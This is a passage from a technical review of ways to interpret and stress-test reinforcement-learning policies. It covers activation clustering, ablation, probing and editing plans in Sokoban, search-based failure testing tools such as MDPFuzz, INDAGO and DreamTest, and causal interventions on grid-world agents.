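Baram and colleagues tried between 15 and 25 clusters because they found larger graphs too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simplistic. The number chosen can hide a failure. If ARLIN had merged the two LunarLander failure clusters in equal proportion, the estimates of −90 and 60 in the earlier example would have averaged −15. The merged cluster would look like a moderately surprising failure, even though the critic's estimates gave no sign of failure in half of its episodes. Rerunning the analysis with different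 settings and random seeds shows which moments are consistently grouped together.

Low confidence is ambiguous even in a well-defined cluster. Tapley and colleagues offer three explanations: the policy had too little training there, that part of the task is especially hard, or the choice of action has no consequences. The third applied when the Hopper's foot was in mid-air. An analyst with a simulator can restart it from states in the cluster, force each plausible action in turn and then let the policy continue. If the returns are about the same, the low confidence is harmless. If they differ, the analyst may be able to tell from a training log whether the policy had rarely visited such states or had visited them often and still not learned what to do.

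ARLIN's demonstration doesn't measure how often its interpretations are right. It covers one public policy in one simple task, and the images support the interpretations of three clusters that ARLIN's developers selected. Estimating an error rate would require testing the toolkit on several policies with known faults and counting the faults it found and the false alarms it raised. Bissey and colleagues later made an activation map for their CyberStrike policy, but another map doesn't provide those counts. For now, the clusters ARLIN flags are good places to start looking for faults.

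### Disabling parts of the network

Clusters, like recorded behaviour, show only correlations. A simple way to test whether a behaviour depends on part of the network is to disable that part and see what goes wrong, a method called ablation. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) borrowed the idea from neuroscience in *How Do You Act?* They trained policies on three control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart, and balancing a pole that starts upright on a cart. Each policy network had one layer of 400 units and another of 300. They forced a block of neighbouring units in one layer to output zero for a whole episode, recorded the return, and repeated this with other blocks containing between 5% and 90% of the layer.

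In the balancing task, disabling up to half of the first layer generally didn't affect the return, but disabling even small parts of the second layer reduced it sharply. The pattern was nearly reversed for the pendulum policy. Disabling up to a third of its second layer had little effect, but its return fell steadily as more of the first layer was disabled. A few ablations in the swing-up tasks even improved the return, possibly because the disabled units had been counteracting others.

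Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer encodes how to swing a pole up and the second encodes how to control the cart. This fits the results, but the evidence is weak because they compared only one policy for each task, and separately trained networks may divide the work between layers differently. Setting units to zero may also produce activations that the rest of the network never received in training, and this disruption can make a policy fail even if the zeroed units held nothing essential.

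Meyes and colleagues also used UMAP to plot the path of the activations through an episode of the cart swing-up task. The path had separate sections for swinging up, stabilising and balancing. During balancing it kept jumping between two branches, one for each direction of the cart, although the pole was nearly still. They were surprised that very similar states produced such different activations, and they suggest that the network may respond differently depending on when a state occurs. A more likely explanation is that a small difference in the observation, such as which way the pole is starting to fall, switches many units on or off, because the network they describe has no memory and must produce the same activations whenever it receives the same observation. For a toolkit like ARLIN, this means that two clusters may represent nearly the same situation.

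### Finding and editing plans in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports a more precise test on a policy that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The policy is model-free, meaning that its developers gave it no explicit model of the game with which to try out moves. Bush and colleagues tested whether it had nevertheless learned to plan, that is, to choose what to do by forming sequences of future actions and evaluating their consequences.

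Each of the network's three layers has a memory grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for each square. The network updates this memory three times before every move. Bush and colleagues looked for two kinds of information about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each is labelled up, down, left, right or never.

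Bush and colleagues used linear probes to find this information. A probe takes the 32 numbers for one square, g, and calculates a score wₖ·g for each label k, where wₖ is a list of 32 weights. It predicts the label with the highest score. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. They also trained probes on the visible board alone, to check that the memory contained something a probe could not easily calculate from the board. The memory probes predicted the labels far better. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly improved their predictions, so the network apparently stores the information for each square at that square's place in the grid.

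As the ForageWorld decoding showed, being able to predict an agent's future from its network's activations does not necessarily mean that the network is planning. Bush and colleagues therefore checked whether the predictions improved when the network had more time. They forced the player to stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra memory updates, and the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate. In another set of puzzles, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the player needs to enter later. The policy solved at least half of these without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This is the expected result if the network works backward from the far end of the corridor.

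The decisive experiment edited the memory. Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which the player could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. The policy normally takes the short option. To change this, they added a probe's weights for a label to the memory at particular squares:

new g = g + wₖ

At every step, the researchers added "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route until the player or the box had moved on from it. They counted an edit as a success only if the policy solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

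| Layer edited | Player's path: probe weights | Player's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe weights worked better in every layer, but the random weights still succeeded about 30% of the time in most columns. For the player's path, success rates varied widely between sets of random weights, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. Some arbitrary disturbances evidently divert the policy too, perhaps by making the short route unusable. When Bush and colleagues edited only the long route, success rates fell, especially for the player's path.

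A further experiment addresses much of this concern. Bush and colleagues made 200 puzzles with corridors that the policy never solved without extra time. Adding the right direction at one or two squares enabled it to solve puzzles it would otherwise have failed. Disruption alone probably could not do that. The effect also depended on the layer. In the second layer, marking the player's step into the corridor was highly effective, while marking the push that clears the entrance worked no better than random weights. In the third layer, marking the push was more effective than marking the step.

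The decoded plans can also reveal weaknesses. In five example puzzles, Bush and colleagues removed a wall during the episode to open a shorter route for a box. The plan switched to the new route in three puzzles and stayed the same in two. The researchers suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching for better ones. A treatment policy with the same weakness might continue a course of treatment after a better option became available.

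### Later studies of Sokoban policies

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a policy with the same architecture and found that they could often read its plan without probes. Each layer has 32 channels, one for each number stored at a square. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 that represent future movements of the player or the boxes. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will move right.

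To test these labels, the researchers cleared what each channel had stored from earlier steps and recalculated its value from the current observation. This disrupts the network less than holding units at zero, because the channel still receives new input and stays closer to its normal range. Clearing the 59 movement channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of that gap arises because there are more movement channels, but clearing a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3%.

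Taufeeque and colleagues also measured how often an edit made the policy take a different action that they had chosen. Editing the box channels directly worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the player's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They conclude that the probes find a representation that is "predictive, not causal", because a probe also gives weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The earlier edits could still succeed because a probe's weights can steer the policy even when they include irrelevant channels alongside the ones that matter.

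Taufeeque and colleagues also examined the weights between channels and worked out how the plan forms. Some weights extend a path forwards from a box, others extend it backwards from a target, and negative values at obstacles erase paths that cannot work. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. They tested this account by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. The policy then solved a 40 by 40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

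The researchers also found that the plan does not represent the length of a route. The policy usually takes the shorter of two routes because that one tends to connect first, but they made it take the longer one. The training reward penalises each step, so the policy had learned a rule of thumb that usually, but not always, picks the route with the higher reward. Tests on ordinary puzzles could easily miss the exceptions. Most of the analysis concerns one network, but the main mechanisms also appeared in four others that the researchers trained separately.

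Two studies from 2026 build on this work. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) applied the probes to new Sokoban policies with two and four layers. The four-layer policy had the more complete plan at the start of an episode, but the two-layer policy caught up within a few steps, and the two performed almost equally well. An inspector who decoded only the first step would have wrongly favoured the deeper network. This part of the study probed the activations without editing them, so it adds little evidence about whether the plans cause the actions.

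In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out such an inspection. They gave a group of six agents a trained Sokoban policy and asked whether it plans, without providing internet access or any of the published results. Du and Chung had divided the original study into 11 findings, and the agents rediscovered an average of 8.33 of them (75.8%) over three runs. The language models may have encountered that study in training, but other research systems that used some of the same models recovered less than 20% of the findings, so recall alone is unlikely to explain the result. The agents were better at finding information with probes than at using it to make effective edits, and they did not discover that the policy plans from both ends. An analyst who delegates this work should therefore check the causal claims most carefully.

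It is unclear how well these methods would work on a decision-support system. Sokoban is unusually convenient because the network's memory has the same layout as the board, and the researchers could guess which facts a plan would need. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban and report preliminary results from a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether policies generally learn to plan. A sepsis policy has no board, so an analyst would have to propose something for the network to represent, such as whether the patient will need a vasopressor within 12 hours, and train a probe to find it. The analyst would then edit that representation and see whether the recommended dose changes as expected.

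## Searching for situations in which the policy fails

Recorded episodes and activations come only from situations the policy happened to encounter. If the simulator can start from any chosen situation, an analyst can search for failures instead. Search methods differ mainly in how the next thing to try is chosen.

### Configurations, failure rules and budgets

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) test a policy that has to steer a car into a marked bay in a 20-bay lot. A test configuration in this task, called Parking, consists of 24 numbers: the target bay, the car's heading, its two starting coordinates and, for each bay, whether a car is parked there. After setting these numbers, the tester doesn't intervene. The policy fails if the car hits another car or has not parked when the time runs out.

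The rule that defines a failure should be separate from the reward. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes functional faults, in which the system enters an unsafe state, from reward faults, in which it earns too little reward. A driverless car that ignores a stop sign may arrive sooner and earn more reward, so a search for low returns could miss this failure. For a sepsis adviser, the rule might count any recommended dose above the hospital's limit as a failure, even if the simulated patient survives.

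A policy can also fail without causing an accident. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) tests teams of policies and looks for episodes in which the members' rewards are too unequal. It measures equality with Jain's index, (Σx)² / (N × Σx²), where x is one member's reward and N is the number of members. If three robots earn 10, 10 and 0, the index is 400/600, or 0.67. Equal rewards would give 1.

A failure reveals a weakness in the policy only if the task was possible. Biagiola and Tonella therefore excluded parking configurations with a car already in the target bay. They also resumed training on the configurations that had caused failures, and the policies learned to handle them, which showed that those tasks were possible.

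The search budget is usually a number of simulator runs, because these take most of the computing time. Published budgets range from 50 runs to 100,000 or more. If the simulator is random, a single run can be misleading, so for such tasks Biagiola and Tonella ran each configuration ten times and counted it as a failure if more than half the runs failed. Under that rule, a road on which the car crashes in four of ten runs counts as a pass, though few operators would accept that crash rate.

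### Why random testing is slow

The simplest search draws configurations at random. If the policy fails in a proportion p of them, finding the first failure takes 1/p episodes on average.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed how long random testing can take to find a failure. One of their tasks was to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, the median of five trained policies fell once in 110,000 episodes. Even a random test as long as the training would have had a 6.5% chance of finding no failure, since (1 − 1/110,000)³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.065.

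They therefore trained a failure predictor, a network that estimates the probability of failure from the starting condition. The final policy failed too rarely to supply examples, so they used episodes from training, when weaker versions of the policy had failed often. The network also received the training iteration and, where relevant, the amount of random exploration at the time. To test the final policy, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed.

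The method assumes that weak and strong versions of the policy fail in similar situations. For example, awkward starting poses might be ten times as likely as ordinary ones to cause a fall, both early and late in training. Estimating that ratio from early episodes takes little computation, and the ratio is enough for the search, which only has to rank configurations. But if the final policy fails in a way that earlier versions did not, the predictor has no examples of that failure to learn from.

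The assumption held well enough in the two tasks. The table gives the median expected number of episodes to the first failure across five policies, with the range in brackets. In Driving, a failure was any collision with a wall.

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replaying training failures, newest first | No failures found | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
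| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

The median reduction was 198-fold in Driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours with random search and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Replaying old failures is simple and often worth trying, but a policy may have learned to handle those cases while still failing in others.

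A search like this deliberately picks hard configurations, so the proportion of its tests that fail is not the policy's failure rate. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling. They select each configuration with a probability proportional to its natural frequency times √f, where f is its predicted failure probability, and then weight each failure to offset the change in sampling frequency. If the search picks one type of configuration 20 times as often as it naturally occurs, each failure of that type counts as one twentieth of a failure. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 15,000 episodes with this method and 510,000 with random testing. In Driving, the corresponding numbers were 750 and 11,000.

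They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid policy. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The weighted method picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked. The weighted method works poorly when the predictor badly underestimates a configuration's risk, because the search will rarely select that configuration and a limited test will then usually underestimate the failure rate.

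### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is a software-testing method that makes many small random changes to a program's inputs. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, adapted it to policies:

1. The program runs the policy from many random starting states, and again from slightly altered copies. The difference in return between the two runs is the state's sensitivity.
2. It picks a state from this pool, favouring sensitive ones, and alters it.
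3. It runs the policy from the altered state and records any failure. If the policy passes, the state joins the pool provided that its return was lower than the original's or its episode was unlike earlier ones.

The program checks whether an episode is unlike earlier ones by fitting a statistical model to all the states seen so far. Pang and colleagues presented this novelty check as the method's main feature and reported that it found more failures.

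Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, came to the opposite conclusion. They found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, the pool filled with the final states of earlier episodes instead of their starting states, so later tests could begin at a failure. They rewrote the program and ran 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks. Fuzzing beat random testing in six, but the version without the novelty check always found at least as many failures as the version with it, including 33% more in a driving simulator and 175% more in aircraft collision avoidance. It also took less than half the time in every task except driving.

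In the seventh task, Lunar Lander, the policy failed in about 0.5% of configurations and fuzzing did no better than chance. Mazouni and colleagues suspected that the failures were evenly scattered, which would leave no pattern to guide a search. However, when they tested four million evenly spaced configurations, they found dense clusters of failures that the fuzzer had not exploited.

### Genetic search over episodes

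A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats. The candidates in STARLA, the tool that Zolfagharian and colleagues built, are whole episodes. It favours three kinds:

- episodes with a low return;
- episodes that a second model considers likely to contain a functional fault;
- episodes in which the policy was unsure, measured by the average gap between its two highest action probabilities.

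The second model can't learn much from raw states, which almost never repeat exactly. STARLA therefore groups states by their Q-values. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same abstract state if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁,a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂,a)/d⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up and d sets how coarse the groups are. With d = 5, a state with Q-values of 12 and 8 gives 3 and 2, and so does a state with 14 and 6. The model then predicts faults from which abstract states an episode contains. STARLA also uses these groups to combine episodes, joining the start of one to the end of another at a point where both pass through the same abstract state. The two states are only similar, so the tester has to run the policy to find out whether it would really produce the combined episode.

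STARLA found significantly more functional faults in DQN policies for two simple control tasks than random testing did with the same number of episodes. But it groups states using the network's own estimates, so it has the same weakness as the HIGHLIGHTS summaries. If the network rates a dangerous state as highly as a safe one, both can end up in the same group, and the fault model cannot distinguish them.

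### Predicting failures from the training log

Biagiola and Tonella's tool, INDAGO, also learns from weaker versions of the policy, and adds a search. It trains a classifier to predict failure, using the configuration and outcome of every episode in the training log except the earliest, in which the policy acted almost at random.

The classifiers were poor by ordinary standards. In Parking, 24% of the configurations that the classifier flagged were failures in the log (its precision), and it flagged 17% of all the failures (its recall). Precision and recall were 62% and 48% for a walking humanoid, and 25% and 12% for driving on generated tracks. Such a classifier can still guide a search, which only requires an indication of which changes make failure more likely.

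INDAGO's hill climber starts from a recorded failure, which the final policy may now handle. It calculates which number in the configuration most affects the predicted risk, changes that number, and keeps the change if the predicted risk rises. For example, it might reverse the starting direction of a car that faces the target bay. The alternative, a genetic search, also starts from recorded failures. Each method proposed 100 configurations, and the table shows the average number that made the final policy fail.

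| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest-risk configurations from a large random sample | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic search | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Replaying failures from the log, without any search, produced 31 failures in Parking, more than either search, and 13 in Driving. Replay can do poorly when the log contains few failures. When Biagiola and Tonella trained new policies in easier versions of the tasks, they had only 17 usable training failures in Parking and 13 in Driving. They then trained the predictor on measures of how close the policy came to failing, such as how far the car strayed from the centre of the road. In Driving, hill climbing with this predictor found 10 failures, compared with 2 from replay.

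### Starting with the hardest tasks

All these methods need returns, Q-values or a training log. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) presents Prior Random Testing, which needs none of them. The tester first decides which configurations make the task hardest. The program tries those early, then spreads its tests as evenly as possible over the rest of the range.

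Suppose a configuration is one number between 0 and 1, and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the widest gap is 0.5, which is 0.2 from the nearest test. The end point, 1, is 0.3 from the nearest test, so the program tries it next. If a configuration has several numbers, finding the emptiest spot exactly would take too long, so the program sets one number at a time. It starts with the one that has the widest gap, and then uses only earlier tests with similar values.

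This rule tends to pick extreme values first. That suits Cart Pole, where the policy must balance a pole on a cart, because large initial tilts and speeds are hardest. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. Lin and colleagues expected a standing start at the bottom to be hardest, so they shifted the early tests to the middle of the range.

The methods were compared on policies that each failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table shows the average number of tests needed to find the first failure, over 20 repetitions. CureFuzz is another fuzzer, and QD is a search that concentrates on low-reward runs.

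| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Random | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

Prior Random Testing did best in three tasks, although its lead over CureFuzz and QD in the humanoid task was not statistically significant. MDPFuzz did best in Mountain Car, but the count leaves out the 2,000 passing runs it needed beforehand, which makes the win less impressive. The Mountain Car policy fails in 56 of 100,000 runs, so 2,000 random runs have about a two-in-three chance of including a failure.

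The reward-guided methods did poorly where low rewards did not lead towards failures. Every successful Cart Pole episode earns exactly 500, so the reward cannot indicate which passing configuration came closest to failing. In Lunar Lander, passing configurations in the centre of the range earn low rewards and draw the search away from the failures at the edge. This may also be why fuzzing failed to exploit the clusters that Mazouni and colleagues found. In Mountain Car, low rewards surround the failures, so MDPFuzz could follow them to the failures.

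Prior Random Testing depends on the tester's judgement of difficulty, which can be wrong. The Mountain Car failures were some way from the middle, which slowed the method. In a more worrying example from medicine, a tester might start with the sickest patients, but severity of illness did not reveal the weakness in the sepsis model that Sivaraman and colleagues examined.

### Blocks and points

Lin and colleagues used the same method to map the failures of nine policies, trained with eight algorithms, in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car. Many failures formed continuous blocks. These blocks tended to lie where the task was hardest and appeared under different training algorithms, which suggests that they come from the task more than from any one policy. Other failures were isolated points with no obvious connection to difficulty.

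A block of failures is relatively easy to find and use. If it covers a tenth of the range in each of two dimensions, 100 evenly spaced tests are enough to hit it. Testing small variations of the first failure then reveals more failures and eventually the block's edges, which an operator can turn into a rule such as "do not use above this speed". However, a search scored by how many failures it finds can use all its tests inside one block. QD found many failures in Cart Pole but missed a whole region of them.

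Nearby tests don't help a search find an isolated failure, because they pass, often with normal returns. The chance of finding it therefore depends almost entirely on how many tests the analyst runs and how well they are spread. Users also cannot easily learn to avoid it. Before reporting a failure as isolated, an analyst should run more tests close to it, because a block of failures smaller than the spacing between tests also looks like a single point.

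The humanoid's failures could not be mapped in this way because its configuration has 47 numbers, and trying every combination of just two values for each would take 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion, tests. A sepsis patient's chart can easily contain 47 numbers too.

### DreamTest: predicting the whole episode

INDAGO's classifier predicts an episode's outcome directly from its configuration, without using what happens in between. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a world model on the full training log, including the observation, action and reward at every step. A world model is a network that predicts how an episode will unfold.

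Given a new configuration, the world model sets up an internal state, predicts the policy's first action, updates the state, and continues step by step. This produces an imagined episode without running the simulator or the policy. Training includes predicting several steps ahead without the recorded observations, because the model won't have observations in use. Each update is partly random, so one configuration can lead to different imagined episodes.

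At every step t, the model outputs the probability dₜ that the episode ends there and the probability yₜ that such an ending would be a failure. It learns yₜ only from the final steps of recorded episodes, so yₜ means little at a step where the episode is unlikely to end. DreamTest therefore weights it by the probability of ending at that step:

score = Σₜ (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₜ₋₁) × dₜ × yₜ

Suppose an episode lasts at most three steps. The ending probabilities at those steps are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the failure probabilities are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The episode ends at the first step with probability 0.1, at the second with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and at the third with 0.45. The score is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.225. DreamTest averages this score over several imagined episodes.

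Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on Parking, on a humanoid that must stay upright for 300 steps, and on DonkeyCar, in which a policy drives from camera images on generated tracks. They compared it with five predictors that use only the configuration as input, including INDAGO's classifier. Their main measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores the failure rate. The last column of the table gives the chance that DreamTest ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen pass, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

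| Configurations | DreamTest | Best rival | Gain | Failure ranked above pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking (1.4% fail) | 0.120 | 0.061 | 97% | 0.82 |
| Humanoid (6.6% fail) | 0.198 | 0.177 | 12%, not significant | 0.80 |
| DonkeyCar (12.8% fail) | 0.422 | 0.304 | 39% | 0.83 |
| *Shifted:* Parking, target bays absent from training | 0.067 | 0.058 | 16%, not significant | 0.63 |
| *Shifted:* Parking, starting positions beyond the training range | 0.203 | 0.083 | 145% | 0.81 |
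| *Shifted:* Humanoid, 20% most unusual torso heights | 0.298 | 0.231 | 29% | 0.78 |
| *Shifted:* Humanoid, 5% most unusual torso heights | 0.327 | 0.303 | 8%, not significant | 0.77 |
| *Shifted:* DonkeyCar, 20% most winding roads | 0.475 | 0.329 | 44% | 0.75 |

The absolute scores are less impressive than the relative gains. A 97% improvement in Parking still leaves a score of 0.120, so most of the configurations that DreamTest flags will pass. The humanoid and DonkeyCar scores are higher on the shifted sets, probably because the policy fails more often there, which raises the score of any ranking. The last column, which does not depend on the failure rate, falls in every shifted set, slightly in most and sharply for unfamiliar target bays. The shifted humanoid and DonkeyCar sets also cover only the extremes of familiar kinds of configuration.

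Predicting the whole episode was important in two of the three tasks. When Xu and colleagues had the trained network evaluate the configuration directly, the score on the log's original labels fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in DonkeyCar and from 0.156 to 0.121 in Parking. The score in the humanoid task hardly changed, perhaps because the humanoid's starting pose largely determines whether it falls.

To test whether better predictions help find more failures, Xu and colleagues combined each predictor with three searches and ran the 50 configurations that each combination proposed. They counted only novel failures, meaning configurations that the log did not already list as failures. The table gives averages for groups of ten models.

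| Task | DreamTest, ranking a random sample | DreamTest, genetic search | DreamTest, hill climbing | Best rival with its best search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 6.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 21.4 | 19.9 | 17.6 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 6.8 |

With the best search for each task, DreamTest found 29%, 22% and 79% more novel failures than the best competing method, although the humanoid difference was not significant. Random testing and MDPFuzz found fewer than one novel failure in Parking and DonkeyCar and at most four for the humanoid. However, the best search varied by task, and a tester with only 50 runs would not know in advance which to choose. With the wrong search, DreamTest would have found fewer novel failures in DonkeyCar than the best competing method.

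DreamTest is a fast alternative to slow simulation. Training one model took between 20 minutes and an hour, and scoring a configuration takes about a millisecond. But its actions come from a model trained to imitate those in the training log, not from the frozen policy itself. In DonkeyCar, the imitation accounted for only 64% of the variation in the logged actions, and the imagined car sometimes drives past the point where the real one crashed. Xu and colleagues argue that the ranking can hold despite such errors, and they use the score only for ranking, not as a probability of failure. They list querying the real policy as a future improvement.

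### How failures are miscounted

A training log records how earlier versions of the policy performed. When Xu and colleagues re-ran thousands of logged configurations with the final policy, the outcome changed for 2.0% of them in Parking, 7.9% for the humanoid and 10.0% in DonkeyCar.

Even the 2.0% of outcomes that changed in Parking is serious, because failures are rare. Of the 4,547 Parking configurations Xu and colleagues re-ran, 71 changed from failure to pass and 20 from pass to failure. The log's failure rate of 2.6% implies about 118 recorded failures, so roughly 60% of them were out of date. The same calculation gives 59% for the humanoid and 38% for DonkeyCar. Some of the changes in those two tasks may be due to chance, since Biagiola and Tonella describe both simulators as random and Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Repeated runs would distinguish these from real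 changes.

Searches that start from recorded failures can also rediscover them. In DonkeyCar, genetic search with DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, of which 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the log and only 3.8 were new. The copies are still useful as evidence that the final policy still fails in those configurations. An analyst can get the same evidence with less computation by replaying the log first, then use the search budget for configurations that are not in it.

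Excluding exact copies is a weak test of novelty. Xu and colleagues treat two configurations as the same only if every number matches to four decimal places, so a failure counts as new even if the car's starting point has moved by only a thousandth of a unit. They therefore also clustered the failures by behaviour, using the car's path or the humanoid's height over time. On average, the 3.8 new DonkeyCar failures fell into 1.1 clusters, while the 12.2 that DreamTest found by ranking a random sample fell into 4.8. Because these counts depend on how finely the algorithm divides the data, they repeated the analysis with 2 to 40 clusters. DreamTest usually covered the most clusters, and the main exception was the genetic search in DonkeyCar.

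Even very different configurations can produce the same failure. INDAGO's genetic search found 42 failures in Driving on a wide variety of roads. On a scale where 100% means an even spread over clusters, the roads scored 98% but the car's paths scored 13%, so most of the failures looked alike. Hill climbing found 11 failures, but their paths scored 87%, so a developer would probably learn more from them. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends INDAGO by making the search favour varied configurations as well as risky ones, though this does not guarantee varied failures.

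Failures that look similar can have different causes. A car can leave the road at the same bend because the policy estimated the curve wrongly or because the car entered too fast. One way to test for a shared cause is to retrain the policy on some of the failures in a cluster and check whether the others also disappear.

### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds no failures, the policy may be safe or the search may be poor. Lin and colleagues also tested G-Model, which trains a generative network to write new test configurations. In Mountain Car, 19 of its 20 attempts ran 100,000 tests each without finding a failure. Random testing had found 56 failures in the same policy with 100,000 tests. The generative network had not trained properly, and G-Model kept testing a small part of the configuration range.

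A long directed search that finds no failures can be weaker evidence of reliability than a random test of the same length, because a random test without failures at least lets an analyst calculate an upper limit on the failure rate under the tested conditions. Uesato and colleagues suggest running both side by side, which takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

Analysts can also check the search itself by running it on a version of the policy with known failures, such as an earlier one from training. Finding no failures in the final version means little unless the search can find these known ones, and even then the result holds only for the configurations, failure rule and simulator that the analyst chose. It does not cover failures that appear only against an opponent trained to exploit the policy, or failures caused by something the simulator leaves out. Zolfagharian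 (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, accepts that no testing method can guarantee finding every safety violation, and pairs STARLA with a monitor that tracks the policy's Q-values during use and warns of likely violations before they happen.

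## Experiments that change what the policy sees

A search can find a hundred crashes at the same kind of bend without revealing what the policy was reacting to. To find out, an analyst runs a controlled experiment. They pick a moment from an episode, change one thing, let the frozen policy continue, and compare its action and the final outcome with those of the unaltered run. Everything else stays the same, including the simulator's random numbers, so any difference comes from the change.

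An analyst can change either the policy's observation or the situation itself. Suppose a simulated sepsis patient has a blood pressure of 90. Showing the policy a reading of 60 without changing the patient measures the harm a false reading would do. Lowering the patient's actual pressure to 60 tests whether the policy responds well to a sicker patient, for whom a different dose may be right. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses changes to the situation itself, including some that produce states the policy could not have encountered in training.

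### The pill or the floor

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, demonstrates the method with policies that move around small grids. In one task, the policy walks up a T-shaped maze and turns left or right to reach a rewarded pill. Policy A trained only on mazes in which the floor type, grass or sand, always indicated which side the pill was on. Policy B trained on all four combinations of floor type and pill side.

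In mazes where floor and pill match, both policies almost always collect the pill. "It goes to the pill" and "it goes where the floor indicates" predict the same turn in every such episode, so recording a million more would not favour either explanation. Déletang and colleagues therefore moved the pill at random without changing the floor, and changed the floor without moving the pill. They estimated these probabilities from 1,000 runs:

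| Probability that the policy goes | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| left, when the pill is on the left in a matched maze | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| right, when the pill is on the right in a matched maze | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| left, when the analyst puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| right, when the analyst puts the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| to the side that matches grass, when the analyst lays grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |
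| to the side that matches sand, when the analyst lays sand | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Policy A follows the floor and policy B follows the pill. (The paper's text pairs sand with the left side and its table pairs sand with the right, but the conclusion is the same either way.)

The difference between watching and intervening has a standard notation. P(T | R) is the probability of turn T in episodes where the pill happens to be at R, and P(T | do(R)) is the probability when the analyst puts it there. With F for the floor, the second quantity is

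P(T | do(R)) = Σ_F P(T | R, F) × P(F)

The sum weights each floor by how common it is overall. Policy A almost always turns left on one floor and almost never on the other, wherever the pill is, so if each floor occurs half the time, the sum is about 0.5. The ordinary probability P(T | R) weights each floor by how often it appears with that pill position. In matched mazes, only one floor appears with that position, so P(T | R) is close to 1.

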